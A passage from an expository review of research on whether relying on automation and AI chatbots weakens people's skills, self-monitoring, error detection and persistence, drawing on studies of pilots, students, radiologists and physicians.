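| Altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| Heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% |
| All airspeed indicators | 100% | 94% | 94% |

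Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many didn't follow it up. All five who didn't compare their altimeter with the other altimeters strayed from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. So noticing a problem may be of little use without a habit of checking it.

Casner and colleagues' 2014 study tested each pilot on one day, with no earlier scores and no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it can't show that these pilots had once been better. A 1971 experiment makes a decline more plausible. Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months, and found that their hand-eye skills held up while their memory for procedures and their awareness of position got much worse. In the 2014 study, pilots whose minds wandered more also made more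 navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Following along with the automation may preserve the skill, or attentive pilots may be better navigators anyway.

### How AI differs

The skills these tools seemed to weaken were ones that the tools had taken over and people had stopped using, such as noticing landmarks or tracking a flight. Skills that people had learned thoroughly, or kept practicing, held up well. None of this research shows that a tool made people question themselves less or give up sooner in general, but few of the studies tested for such effects.

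AI could have wider effects than earlier tools because it can do more of the work. A student with a calculator still has to decide which numbers to divide, and someone using a search engine has to compare pages and build an argument from them. A chatbot can do those parts too, and also the planning and checking, for an essay, a proof or a computer program. Someone who relied on GPS to navigate still had many other occasions to plan and check, but someone who uses AI for most mental work may have few. Errors in a chatbot's reasoning may also be harder to notice than a wrong GPS direction, which can lead to a dead end, or a faulty altimeter, which a pilot can compare with others.

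There is still little direct evidence on this. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 563 empirical papers on older digital technologies but only 21 on AI. The AI papers dealt mostly with higher-level abilities such as critical thinking, but relied heavily on self-reports. Because Žnidarič and colleagues searched only for papers about harm, their review can't show whether harm outweighs benefit.

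### Skills that people no longer need

One reply is that societies are right to drop skills they no longer need. As *The cost of saving* recounts, Socrates warns in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing will weaken memory and give people only the appearance of wisdom, and people later had similar fears about the printing press. Few people today would give up writing to have a stronger memory. The reply works well for long division, because calculators are cheap, nearly always available and almost never wrong.

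Relying on a tool works less well where the tool can fail badly. Dahmani and Bohbot give the example of the Inuit in northern Canada, who traditionally navigate by wind, snowdrift patterns and the stars. The most direct GPS route there is rarely the best because it doesn't account for safety, and relying on GPS can be fatal if the device breaks down. Aviation regulators have decided to preserve some skills that automation usually makes unnecessary. Casner and colleagues explain that American pilots are not allowed to fly under instrument rules after six months of inactivity.

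Losing the ability to check a tool's work is a problem because people need it to find out whether the tool has failed. More reliable systems, or a second AI that checks the first, could reduce that need, especially as AI improves. But Bainbridge's argument concerns rare failures, and a more reliable machine gives its operator even less practice at handling them. How much skill is worth keeping therefore depends on how much harm a failure would do. A family that gets its recipes from a chatbot can put up with an occasional bad dinner, but a hospital that uses AI to find tumours may want its doctors to be able to find them without it.

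## Do people question and judge themselves less well with AI?

Students who write with a chatbot plan and check their work differently from those who write without one. In surveys, the people who use AI most tend to report the least reflection, and in experiments, people greatly overestimate how well they did with AI. It is less clear whether AI causes these problems. Researchers surveyed people only once, so the results can't show whether heavy AI use or low reflection came first. And people who took the same test without AI overestimated their scores by just as much.

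### Planning and checking in a writing task

Some of the earliest experimental evidence comes from Fan and colleagues, who called the problem "metacognitive laziness". They randomly assigned 117 university students to do a writing task with help from ChatGPT, a human expert or writing analytics tools, or with no extra help. They recorded what the students did as they worked, and from this worked out how often the students used processes such as planning and monitoring, and in what order.

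The groups differed in both respects. The ChatGPT group improved their essays the most, but they did not gain significantly more knowledge than the others or transfer it better. All the groups were about equally motivated afterwards, so a loss of interest probably doesn't explain the differences.

Fan and colleagues suggested that students may come to depend on ChatGPT and hand over their monitoring along with the writing. Carrigan (2026), in *Generative AI and metacognitive laziness*, finds the concept of metacognitive laziness useful but is sceptical of the experiment's design. Carrigan sees a risk that people become more passive throughout the process, including in the parts they still do themselves.

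The traces show that students worked differently with ChatGPT, but not necessarily worse. If a chatbot has already fixed the grammar, a student has less reason to reread for it. It would be laziness only if the students skipped checks they still needed. Skipping those checks might have made them learn less than the other groups, and Fan and colleagues found no significant difference in learning. But with only about 29 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also recorded planning and checking only while students had the help, so it can't show whether they would check their next essay less carefully without it.

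### What workers and students report

In 2025 Lee and colleagues collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers. Workers who trusted AI more reported putting less effort into critical thinking, as Koch (2026) recounts in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*. Those with more confidence in their own abilities were more active in evaluating and steering what the AI produced.

This fits Risko and Gilbert's account of offloading, in which people compare their own ability with the tool's. Workers who think they could do the job better than the tool have a reason to look for faults in its work. But the workers rated their own effort, and less effort can be sensible on a routine task.

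*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) reports that Gerlich (2025) also linked frequent AI use to weaker critical thinking, especially among younger people. The age pattern is hard to interpret because younger and older people differ in education and work experience as well as in how they use AI.

Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, tried to study habits instead of single tasks. They contrast a student who uses AI to get past one hard problem with one who, after routine use, no longer wants to reflect on any coursework. To look for the second kind, they surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities in spring 2025. The students rated how much they trusted and used AI, as well as three habits in their coursework: reflection (monitoring their own understanding), critical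 thinking, and the need to understand why a method works.

Students who used AI more scored lower on all three measures. In the statistical model, a student one standard deviation above average in AI use was 0.66 standard deviations below average in reflection, 0.41 below in critical thinking and 0.21 below in the need to understand. Students who trusted AI more also used it more (0.64), as did those who liked technology, tolerated risk or felt confident with computers. More experience with AI did not weaken the pattern.

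A link of 0.66 is very strong for a study of habits, and part of it may come from the questionnaire itself. Choudhuri and colleagues checked whether their scales measured different things, using a ratio that approaches 1 when two scales measure the same thing, and set the limit at 0.90. The ratio was 0.84 for reflection and trust in AI, and 0.81 for reflection and AI use. Both are below the limit, but they are surprisingly high for ideas as different as thinking hard about coursework and trusting a chatbot. Students may have answered many of the questions from one general picture of themselves, for example as a careful scholar or an enthusiastic AI user, though standard checks for this kind of bias did not find a problem.

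*Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* (Kırcaburun, 2026) found weaker links between AI use and lapses in self-checking among 441 students in Türkiye and 218 native English speakers, most of them in the United States, Britain and Canada. The students rated statements such as "I neglect to check whether I fully understand AI outputs when using them." Those who had made AI a bigger part of their lives reported more lapses. The correlations were 0.33 to 0.38, which means AI use accounted for about 11% to 14% of the variation in reported lapses.

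The link was much weaker when Kırcaburun measured students' AI use in hours per week. Hours correlated at only 0.11 to 0.18 with weak monitoring and had no significant link with critical thinking. Kırcaburun concludes that how students use AI may matter more than how often. Ratings of AI use and ratings of carelessness may also go together partly because both depend on how people see themselves, which has less influence on an estimate of hours. In either case, the students were describing how they think while using AI. Someone who rarely checks a chatbot's answers may still check their own work carefully.

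### Why one survey can't show the cause

Suppose a university has 100 reflective students and 100 less reflective ones, and AI has no effect on anyone's habits. The less reflective students find AI more appealing, so 60 of them become heavy users, compared with 30 of the reflective ones. In a survey of all 200, 67% of the heavy users would be less reflective, compared with 36% of the light users. The same result could appear if the students had started out equally reflective and heavy use had made some of them less so.

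Something else could also cause people both to use AI more and to reflect less. A student with two jobs and an essay due tomorrow has less time to reflect and more reason to ask a chatbot. A student who finds a compulsory course boring may also reflect less and use a chatbot more. Researchers can adjust only for the causes they have measured.

A statistical model can make the direction of cause and effect look more certain than it is. Choudhuri and colleagues assumed that trust affects use and that use affects thinking habits, then estimated the strength of each link. The estimates depend on these assumptions and don't test them. They acknowledge that their survey shows associations, not causes, although they introduce it as a study of AI's "persistent effects" on students.

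Some reviews are less careful. Žnidarič and colleagues write that research "indicates that heavy or unreflective AI use erodes metacognitive processes". "Erodes" describes a change in people over time, which a survey taken once can't detect. Their explanation is plausible, though. They argue that people normally start to monitor their work when it feels difficult, and that a quick, fluent answer removes this feeling.

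Less reflective students might use AI more and become even less reflective as a result, which Choudhuri and colleagues call a possible "cognitive debt cycle". To test this, researchers would have to question the same students repeatedly or, better, assign AI use at random.

Surveys of metacognition can also miss lapses, because people can only report the ones they notice. A student who never wonders whether they have understood a chatbot's explanation may sincerely report that they have no trouble understanding. If AI made people worse at noticing their own lapses, surveys could underestimate the effect.

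### Estimating a score achieved with AI

Experiments can avoid this problem by comparing people's estimates of their scores with their actual scores. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people 20 multiple-choice logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test, which American law schools use to select students. The questions require no knowledge of law. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) appeared next to each question, and people had to send it at least one message before answering. At the end, they estimated how many questions they had got right using the AI.

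In the second study, Fernandes and colleagues added a group who worked without AI and offered everyone a small bonus for an accurate estimate.

| Group | People | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 246 | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Study 2, alone | 207 | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

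In the second study, ChatGPT raised scores by about 3.6 points (d = 1.18). People overestimated their scores by almost 4 points whether they used it or worked alone, so using it made them no better at judging how they had done.

Many accounts of the research go further and present AI as the cause of overconfidence. Aalto University's press release is titled *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, and Koch includes a diagram in which the gap between score and estimate widens with AI. The first study gave some support for this. It had no group without AI, so Fernandes and colleagues compared their participants with 3,543 people who had answered the same questions in an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues, and found that general overconfidence was about twice as high with AI. The difference disappeared in the second study, where groups with and without AI took the test under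 the same conditions. The second study is the better comparison because Jansen's participants came from a different sample and had no bonus for accuracy.

People also rated their confidence in each answer, which allows a measure of resolution, or how well they could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. In the second study, AI users were on average 86% confident when they were right and 83% when they were wrong, compared with 78% and 73% for people working alone. If we picked one right and one wrong answer at random from the same person, the right one would have the higher confidence about 62% of the time for AI users and 61% for people working alone, where guessing would give 50%. Resolution was poor in both groups, and AI made little difference to it.

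Fernandes and colleagues also asked people in the first study how they had used ChatGPT. About 59% described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer, while 22% said they had used it to check answers they had worked out themselves. The experiment encouraged this apparent lack of checking by requiring people to consult ChatGPT on every question and giving them a button that copied the whole question.

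Knowing more about AI did not help people judge their scores. Those who rated their own technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more, with a correlation of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second. The effect was small, accounting for about 4% of the differences between people, though Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, called it "a very striking effect" in Aalto University's press release. The correlation may have nothing to do with AI, since people who tend to rate themselves highly would do so for both their technical knowledge and their test performance.

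### Overconfidence among low scorers

People who do badly on a test often overestimate their score the most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues found that this pattern was weaker when people used AI, contrary to the popular worry that AI makes it worse by giving the least able people the most false confidence.

The model gives each person a skill level, θ. The person's chance of getting a question right is Φ(θ), where Φ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Their chance of believing they got it right is Φ((θ + b)/σ), where b is the group's general overconfidence and σ controls how closely people's estimates follow their skill. If σ is 1, everyone's estimate is too high by the same amount on the skill scale. If σ is 2, a difference in skill produces only half as large a difference in estimates, so the weakest people overestimate the most.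 In the second study, σ was 1.53 for people working alone and 1.13 for AI users, and the AI users' value was not clearly different from 1.

This doesn't mean that AI gave low scorers more insight, because scores with ChatGPT bunched together at around 14, leaving fewer very low scorers to be overconfident. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people similar in skill while leaving them equally unaware of how well they had done. The lowest-scoring quarter of AI users still overestimated themselves more than the highest-scoring quarter did, though the gap was about half as large as among people working alone (d of 0.73 against 1.42).

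### Estimating what AI saves

People also misjudge how much time AI saves. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with 2,691 people, using short tasks such as adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medallist or writing a thank-you message. In one study, some people estimated how long a set of tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and others did the tasks while a hidden timer ran.

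| | Predicted time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With a chatbot | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People estimated quite accurately how long they would take alone, but they expected the chatbot to be twice as fast as it was. The time they actually saved was small enough to be due to chance. On the easier tasks, people took about 10 seconds longer with the chatbot, mainly because writing a prompt took so long. They accurately predicted how much effort tasks would take with the chatbot, but they expected working alone to be harder than it was. On a seven-point scale, they expected AI to reduce their effort by 0.90 points, but the actual reduction was 0.62.

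These results apply to tasks that take less than five minutes, where typing a question can take longer than answering it without help. They don't show that people overestimate how much time AI saves on a long report or a large computer program.

Yu and colleagues also report that people underestimate how often they use AI. One group, asked which tasks they would do with AI, chose 33% of them. A second group did the tasks with a chatbot available and used it for 47%. On the easier tasks the figures were 20% and 38%. For five tasks, including the sum 27 + 56, an average of 2% of the first group said they would use AI, but between 21% and 54% of the second group did.

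This is weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than it appears. Yu and colleagues compared two groups, so they never measured whether any individual was wrong about their own use. They also asked people how they would "prefer" to do each task, not what they would do. Someone may prefer to work alone and still use a chatbot placed right below the answer box in a paid online survey. Yu and colleagues counted even a single message to the chatbot as using AI, including when the person was only curious or checking an answer.

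In their third study, people who had to do two tasks with AI then chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had done the first two alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster, so a little experience with the chatbot did not correct the mistake about time and seems to have reinforced it. Yu and colleagues measured this within a single session and note that people may just have continued the way they started.

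### Judging the AI or judging oneself

Fernandes and colleagues' main result is about what people and the AI did together, so it is weak evidence about how people judge their own ability, unless they take credit for the AI's share of the work.

Maier and Koch both expect people to question and judge themselves less well when they use AI. Koch proposes that AI improves what people produce much more than it improves their understanding, and that people then judge themselves by what they produced. If this is right, people who have just got through a hard test with ChatGPT should rate their own reasoning more highly than they did before the test.

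Fernandes and colleagues collected the data needed for a first check. Before and after the test in their first study, they asked people to estimate how many questions they would get right with AI and without it, and how many the AI would get right alone.

| Estimated score out of 20 | Before the test | After the test | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with ChatGPT | 15.96 | 16.50 | 12.98 |
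| Person without ChatGPT | 11.64 | 11.61 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT alone | 16.54 | 17.74 | 13.65 |

People's average estimate of their unaided score did not rise. At 11.61, it was also lower than the 13.62 that people in the second study estimated after working alone, although those people came from a different sample and were offered a bonus for accuracy. Neither result suggests that people took credit for the AI's answers.

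They did greatly overrate ChatGPT, expecting it to get almost 18 questions right by itself when it averaged fewer than 14. This may explain most of their error about the joint score, since someone who believes the AI is nearly always right, and usually accepts its answer, will expect a high score. They also expected about 16 right answers before seeing any questions, and working through all 20 hardly changed their estimate. In earlier experiments that Fernandes and colleagues cite, people overestimated the benefits of even a sham AI system. Yu and colleagues' results on time also fit this explanation, because people judged their own speed well but the chatbot's badly.

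The check has several weaknesses. People answered the same question about their unaided score twice in under an hour, so some may have repeated their first answer. The average could also have stayed steady because some people became more confident and others less so. Nobody in the first study later took a test alone, so Fernandes and colleagues couldn't compare anyone's estimate of their unaided score with an actual one.

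Overrating the AI can still do harm, because someone who thinks a chatbot is right 90% of the time has less reason to check its answers than someone who knows it is right 70% of the time. The accuracy figures are out of date, since the best models in 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4o. As models improve, people's high expectations may become more accurate without people getting better at judging themselves.

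### Self-judgement without the AI

Other researchers have asked people directly about their own understanding, so that it isn't confused with a joint score. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides had 85 participants learn about an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle with one of four chatbots. People who used an ordinary chatbot felt they understood a lot but learned the least. Perceived and actual understanding matched best among those whose chatbot gave "future-self" explanations, a format based on students' wish to consult a more knowledgeable version of themselves. These users also found the work more demanding.

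This is better evidence of false confidence in one's own knowledge. But Eleftheriou and colleagues compared groups of about 21 people who all used some kind of chatbot, so they can't show that chatbot users misjudge themselves more than people who study from a textbook. An ordinary chatbot may create the same illusion of fluency as rereading did for Roediger and Karpicke's students.

Programming students show a similar mismatch. Choudhuri and colleagues describe work by Prather and colleagues in which students using AI reported more confidence and finished faster, but had trouble debugging, explaining their own solutions or adapting when the AI's suggestions failed.

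The most direct evidence on what happens after people stop using AI comes from a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues, which Koch describes. People made decisions with an AI that expressed different levels of confidence in its advice, and their confidence in their own judgements moved towards the AI's. Those who had worked with a highly confident AI stayed more confident once it was no longer available. Immediate feedback on their answers reduced the effect but did not remove it.

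This is a carry-over effect on self-judgement, which neither the surveys nor Fernandes and colleagues' studies could have detected. But Li and colleagues varied how confident the AI sounded, so the result doesn't show that using AI in general makes people overconfident. A hesitant AI might make them less confident. More confidence isn't always a mistake either, since it would improve the calibration of someone who had underestimated themselves. The change may also fade, like the inflated confidence that follows an online search, once people have worked alone for a few days and seen how they do.

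## Do people who rely on AI catch fewer errors?

People often let an AI's mistakes through. In recent experiments, students ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answers more than half the time, and doctors did worse on diagnostic cases when researchers planted errors in its suggestions. But people can miss an error they are able to spot, because they aren't looking for it. To find out whether people lose the ability, researchers have to test them without the AI. A group at MIT did this over a month and found a decline, though it is hard to tell what caused it.

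### Automation bias and complacency

Psychologists studied complacency and automation bias in pilots and other operators of automated systems long before chatbots existed. Complacency means watching an automated system less closely than its failures warrant. Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, for example by copying an invented reference into an essay. It also leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, a tenant might miss a penalty clause that a chatbot left out of its summary of the lease.

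In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and argued that attention plays a central role in both complacency and automation bias. Complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and watching the machine competes with their manual work. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias.

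Attention also helps explain why people check less as a tool becomes more reliable. If a chatbot gets one answer in five wrong, someone who checks ten answers carefully will find about two errors. If it gets one in 200 wrong, they may check for weeks, taking time from their other work, and find nothing. Each fruitless check gives them a reason to skip the next one. They may then be badly prepared when something goes wrong, as Bainbridge warned about automated plants.

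### Ability and willingness to flag errors

Signal detection theory can help show whether people have become less able to spot errors or less willing to flag them. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 AI answers, 20 of which are wrong, and flags 12 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones. A few months later, the reviewer checks another 100 answers of the same kind and flags 8 wrong answers and 3 right ones.

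H is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer flags, and F is the share of right answers that the reviewer flags. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. Ability is d′ = z(H) − z(F). Reluctance to flag, called the criterion, is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. At first the reviewer flags 12 of 20 wrong answers and 8 of 80 right ones, so z(H) is about 0.25, z(F) is about −1.28, d′ is about 1.53 and c is about 0.51.

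| | Wrong answers flagged (of 20) | Right answers flagged (of 80) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 12 | 8 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Later | 8 | 3 | 1.53 | 1.02 |
| If ability had fallen | 8 | 8 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| If the reviewer checked only half the answers | 6 | 4 | 1.12 | 1.08 |

The reviewer now catches a third fewer errors only because they flag answers less readily. They are just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. If a manager asked them to be stricter, they would probably catch 12 errors again, but also raise as many false alarms as before. If the reviewer had caught 8 errors while still flagging 8 right answers, d′ would have dropped, suggesting a real loss of ability.

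But d′ can also fall without such a loss. In the last row, the reviewer checks half the answers as well as ever but accepts the rest unread, which lowers d′ to 1.12. A convincing test of ability therefore has to make sure that people check every answer, for example by paying them for each error they find.

### Students and wrong advice from ChatGPT

Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, gave 342 undergraduates at a Chinese university 24 multiple-choice questions about logic, data and the credibility of claims. Everyone first answered each question alone. One group then gave a final answer without help, while two other groups consulted ChatGPT first, sending up to three messages per question. One of the ChatGPT groups also had to reflect before giving a final answer, by writing down their own reason for their answer, which part of ChatGPT's explanation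 had evidence behind it, and what would make them reject its recommendation.

ChatGPT was wrong on about a third of the questions. On those, students who only consulted it gave its wrong answer 62.4% of the time, compared with 39.7% for students who also reflected. Reflecting took about 18 extra seconds per question. The 62.4% figure overstates ChatGPT's influence because it includes students who had already chosen the same wrong answer before asking.

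Reflection could have worked by making students better at telling good advice from bad, or just by making them more suspicious of all advice. Ren favours the first explanation, reporting that both groups followed ChatGPT about equally often when it was right. But some of Ren's figures contradict each other. Ren reports that students who didn't reflect matched ChatGPT's answer 59% of the time and got 72.4% of the questions right. Out of 100 questions, ChatGPT would be wrong on about 34, and students would follow it on 21 of those. That leaves 38 questions on which they matched a right answer, and at most 13 on which they rejected a wrong one and found the right answer themselves, so they could have got at most about 51% right. The random assignment is a strength, but the size of the effect is uncertain until someone explains this discrepancy or repeats the experiment.

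Ren also asked students to explain their results. After a wrong answer, students who hadn't reflected blamed ChatGPT's advice 0.46 points more on a seven-point scale than those who had. Blaming the chatbot could make it harder to learn from mistakes, since it gives students less reason to ask why they believed it. Ren didn't test whether these students learned less, or how any of the students later did on new questions without ChatGPT.

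### Students and deliberately buggy code

Beginners' programming exercises give students little reason to check an AI's code, because the AI usually gets them right. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues tried to change this in an introductory course at the University of Auckland, described in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026). Their 917 students described what a program should do, and GPT-4o-mini wrote it in C. Whenever the program was correct, the software had the model add a small bug before showing the program to the student. One bug counted every negative number in a list twice, and another started a search one position past the end of the list.

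Students completed about 90% of the tasks they attempted. When the first program they received contained a planted bug, 68% edited the code themselves, and 92% of those edits led to a working program before the student asked the AI again. Half of the edits changed four characters or fewer. When the first program contained a mistake the model had made unprompted, only 45% of students edited it themselves, and 63% of them succeeded.

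The planted bugs were probably easier to fix because the rest of the program was correct. The other failures often came from a student's faulty description, such as asking the model to reverse part of a list that was supposed to be sorted. To fix those, students had to notice a mistake in their own request, so some of these failures tested how well students checked their own work as well as the AI's.

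The students had little chance to show whether they would have noticed the bugs unprompted, because their instructors had warned them that the model was likely to make mistakes and the software showed them which tests a program failed. The experiment therefore measures how well students find and repair a fault they already know about, whereas an AI's mistakes in everyday use often come with no warning. Pădurean and colleagues also had no comparison group working with unaltered code and didn't test the students later, so they can't show that the exercise made students better at checking.

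About 64% of the students agreed that they understood their own code better than code from an AI, and fewer than 6% disagreed. This suggests one reason why AI code is hard to check. Someone checking a loop written by an AI first has to work out what each line is for, which they would already know if they had written it themselves.

### Doctors and wrong advice

Expertise makes people better at rejecting wrong advice, but even experts often accept it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

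| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were right, but the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones when the suggestions were wrong. This fits Osano's suggestion that people need a skill themselves to check work that relies on it. A hospital that looked only at cases where the AI was right could think that experience no longer mattered.

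The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of each gap comes from right suggestions helping people. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that also tested decisions made without advice. Compared with no advice, right advice made accurate decisions much more likely, and wrong advice made them less likely. The review also reports that people defer to an AI more when its answer is harder to check. Showing them the AI's reasons doesn't reliably help, and sometimes increases their trust in a wrong answer.

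In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o), according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. The researchers randomly gave some doctors error-free suggestions and others suggestions containing serious, deliberate mistakes. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed suggestions did significantly worse.

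So, as Parasuraman and Manzey would have expected, a 20-hour course didn't make these doctors immune. It may still have helped, but we can't tell because the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison. In both medical experiments, researchers planted the errors, which may be easier or harder to notice than those an AI makes by itself.

Like the students, these doctors were judging advice in front of them. They might still have diagnosed a new case without advice as well as before.

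### A month of judging news with a chatbot

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), Rani, Danry and colleagues tested 67 people from the United States and Britain, both with and without AI, in three sessions two weeks apart. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a photo with a headline, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items alone.

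Participants were about 21 percentage points more accurate after talking to the chatbot. The table shows how their accuracy without the chatbot changed over the four weeks between the first and last sessions.

| Unaided judgements | Change in accuracy | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the session, before using the chatbot | −6.8 points | Yes (p = 0.13) |
| At the end of the session, just after using it | −15.3 points | Unlikely (p < 0.001) |

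The end-of-session judgements measure a carry-over effect, because people made them minutes after using the chatbot. The judgements at the start of the last session come closer to measuring a lasting effect, because people made them two weeks after the previous session. Those judgements fell, but the evidence is inconclusive because the confidence interval runs from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise.

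Accuracy fell by 7.7 points every two weeks at the end of sessions, just after people had used the chatbot, and by 3.5 points at the start. Rani and colleagues suggest that this is because people partly recovered between sessions, but the difference may be due to chance. Each decline has a standard error of 2.2, so the 4.2-point difference has a standard error of about 3, which is too large to tell the two declines apart with confidence.

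Almost all of the end-of-session decline came from fake items. Accuracy on these fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items barely changed. If people had only become less willing to call things fake, they should have made fewer mistakes about real items. The result therefore looks more like a fall in d′ than a change in criterion. But less effort could have the same effect, because someone who only glances at photos and answers "real" when nothing looks odd will miss fakes they could have caught with a closer look.

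The study's main weakness, which Rani and colleagues acknowledge, is that it had no comparison group that judged the news over the same month without a chatbot. By the third session, people may have been bored or in a hurry, or may have had harder items to judge. Each person also judged only four new items after using the chatbot, so one extra mistake lowered their score by 25 points.

Other parts of the study suggest that people came to trust the chatbot more. Phrases of agreement such as "you're right" rose from 20.9% to 28.5% on Rani and colleagues' measure. This extra trust may have been sensible, because the researchers had already removed the news items on which the chatbot gave wrong answers. They also sorted participants into five types by how their comments changed, but these types are hard to rely on because the researchers quote one person's remark about being "fairly passive"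 as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependency.

Public accounts of the study go further than its results. MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* says that "some people got worse the more they used AI chatbots", which suggests that heavier users declined more. But all the participants followed the same schedule, and the researchers didn't compare different amounts of use. The results give good reason to doubt that the conversations taught people to spot fakes, since participants' unaided accuracy didn't improve.

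### Errors in one's own work

These studies provide little evidence about whether people who rely on AI miss more mistakes in their own work. Ren's students and the doctors judged an AI's advice, the Auckland students repaired an AI's code, and Rani and colleagues' participants judged news items that other people or an AI had made. A programmer who has learned to distrust AI code may still check their own code carelessly.

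None of these studies clearly shows a loss of ability that lasts after the AI is taken away, either. The MIT study comes closest. The workplace evidence comes mainly from doctors who perform colonoscopies.

### When checking less makes sense

Checking less can be reasonable when a tool is nearly always right. The reviewer who became less willing to flag answers missed 12 errors instead of 8 but raised only 3 false alarms instead of 8, for a total of 15 mistakes instead of 16. If a missed error and a false alarm do equal harm, the reviewer has slightly improved. If a missed error does ten times as much harm, total harm rises from 88 to 123, counting each false alarm as 1, and the reviewer should have kept flagging answers as readily as before.

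Deciding whether to check an AI's work is harder when errors are rare. Suppose an AI calculates drug doses for 10,000 prescriptions and gets ten of them wrong. A pharmacist who spends a minute checking each prescription and catches 60% of the errors will work for 167 hours to catch six. That is about 28 hours per error, which is far too long to spend on a misspelt street name but well worth spending on a dose that could kill someone.

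The pharmacist's attention is also likely to fade after thousands of correct doses. If the pharmacist then catches only one of the ten errors, nine wrong doses reach patients. If the AI had made 20 errors and an alert pharmacist had caught 12, only eight would have reached patients. In this example, halving the AI's error rate leaves patients slightly worse off because the pharmacist pays less attention.

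People also have to know how reliable a tool is before they can decide how much to check it, and Fernandes and colleagues' participants greatly overrated ChatGPT. Even an accurate estimate of an AI's average reliability can mislead, because its errors may be concentrated in unusual cases. A pharmacist who has seen an AI calculate 5,000 adult doses correctly has learned little about how well it calculates doses for premature babies.

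It may therefore be better to check selectively than to check everything a little less carefully. If five of the ten errors were among 500 prescriptions for the most dangerous drugs, the pharmacist could check just those in about eight hours and expect to prevent three errors. Errors would also turn up more often, at one in 100 prescriptions instead of one in 1,000, which might make it easier to stay alert. But the pharmacist has to know which prescriptions are dangerous and keep identifying them even when the AI has been right all week.

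## Do people give up sooner after using AI?

Using a chatbot for a few minutes can make people solve fewer problems once it is gone, and in some experiments they also skip more of them. But programming students who received AI explanations of their errors on and off for a term persisted about as much as their classmates when the explanations stopped. Persistence is only one part of error tolerance, and researchers have barely begun to measure whether AI changes how willing people are to make mistakes and learn from them.

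### Three experiments on losing a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people in total. In each, a randomly assigned group worked through a set of problems with an AI assistant (GPT-5) in a sidebar, while a control group worked without it. The assistant already had the problem and would give the full answer to anyone who asked. The assistant then disappeared, and both groups did three more problems alone. People could skip any problem by clicking a button.

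The first two experiments used fractions. In the first, 354 people did 12 practice problems that began with 3/5 + 1/4 and got harder. The second, with 667 people, added a short pretest and gave the control group a panel of worked examples that disappeared before the final problems, so that both groups lost some form of help. In the third, 201 people answered practice questions for the SAT (an American college entrance exam) about pairs of short texts, such as two with opposing views on whether video game tournaments are a sport.

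The table shows what people did with the final three problems. The last column is the remainder after the solved and skipped problems.

| Experiment | Group | Solved | Skipped | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | AI | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| | Control | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| 2. Fractions, with pretest | AI | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| | Control | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| 3. Reading | AI | 76% | 8% | 16% |
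| | Control | 89% | 1% | 10% |

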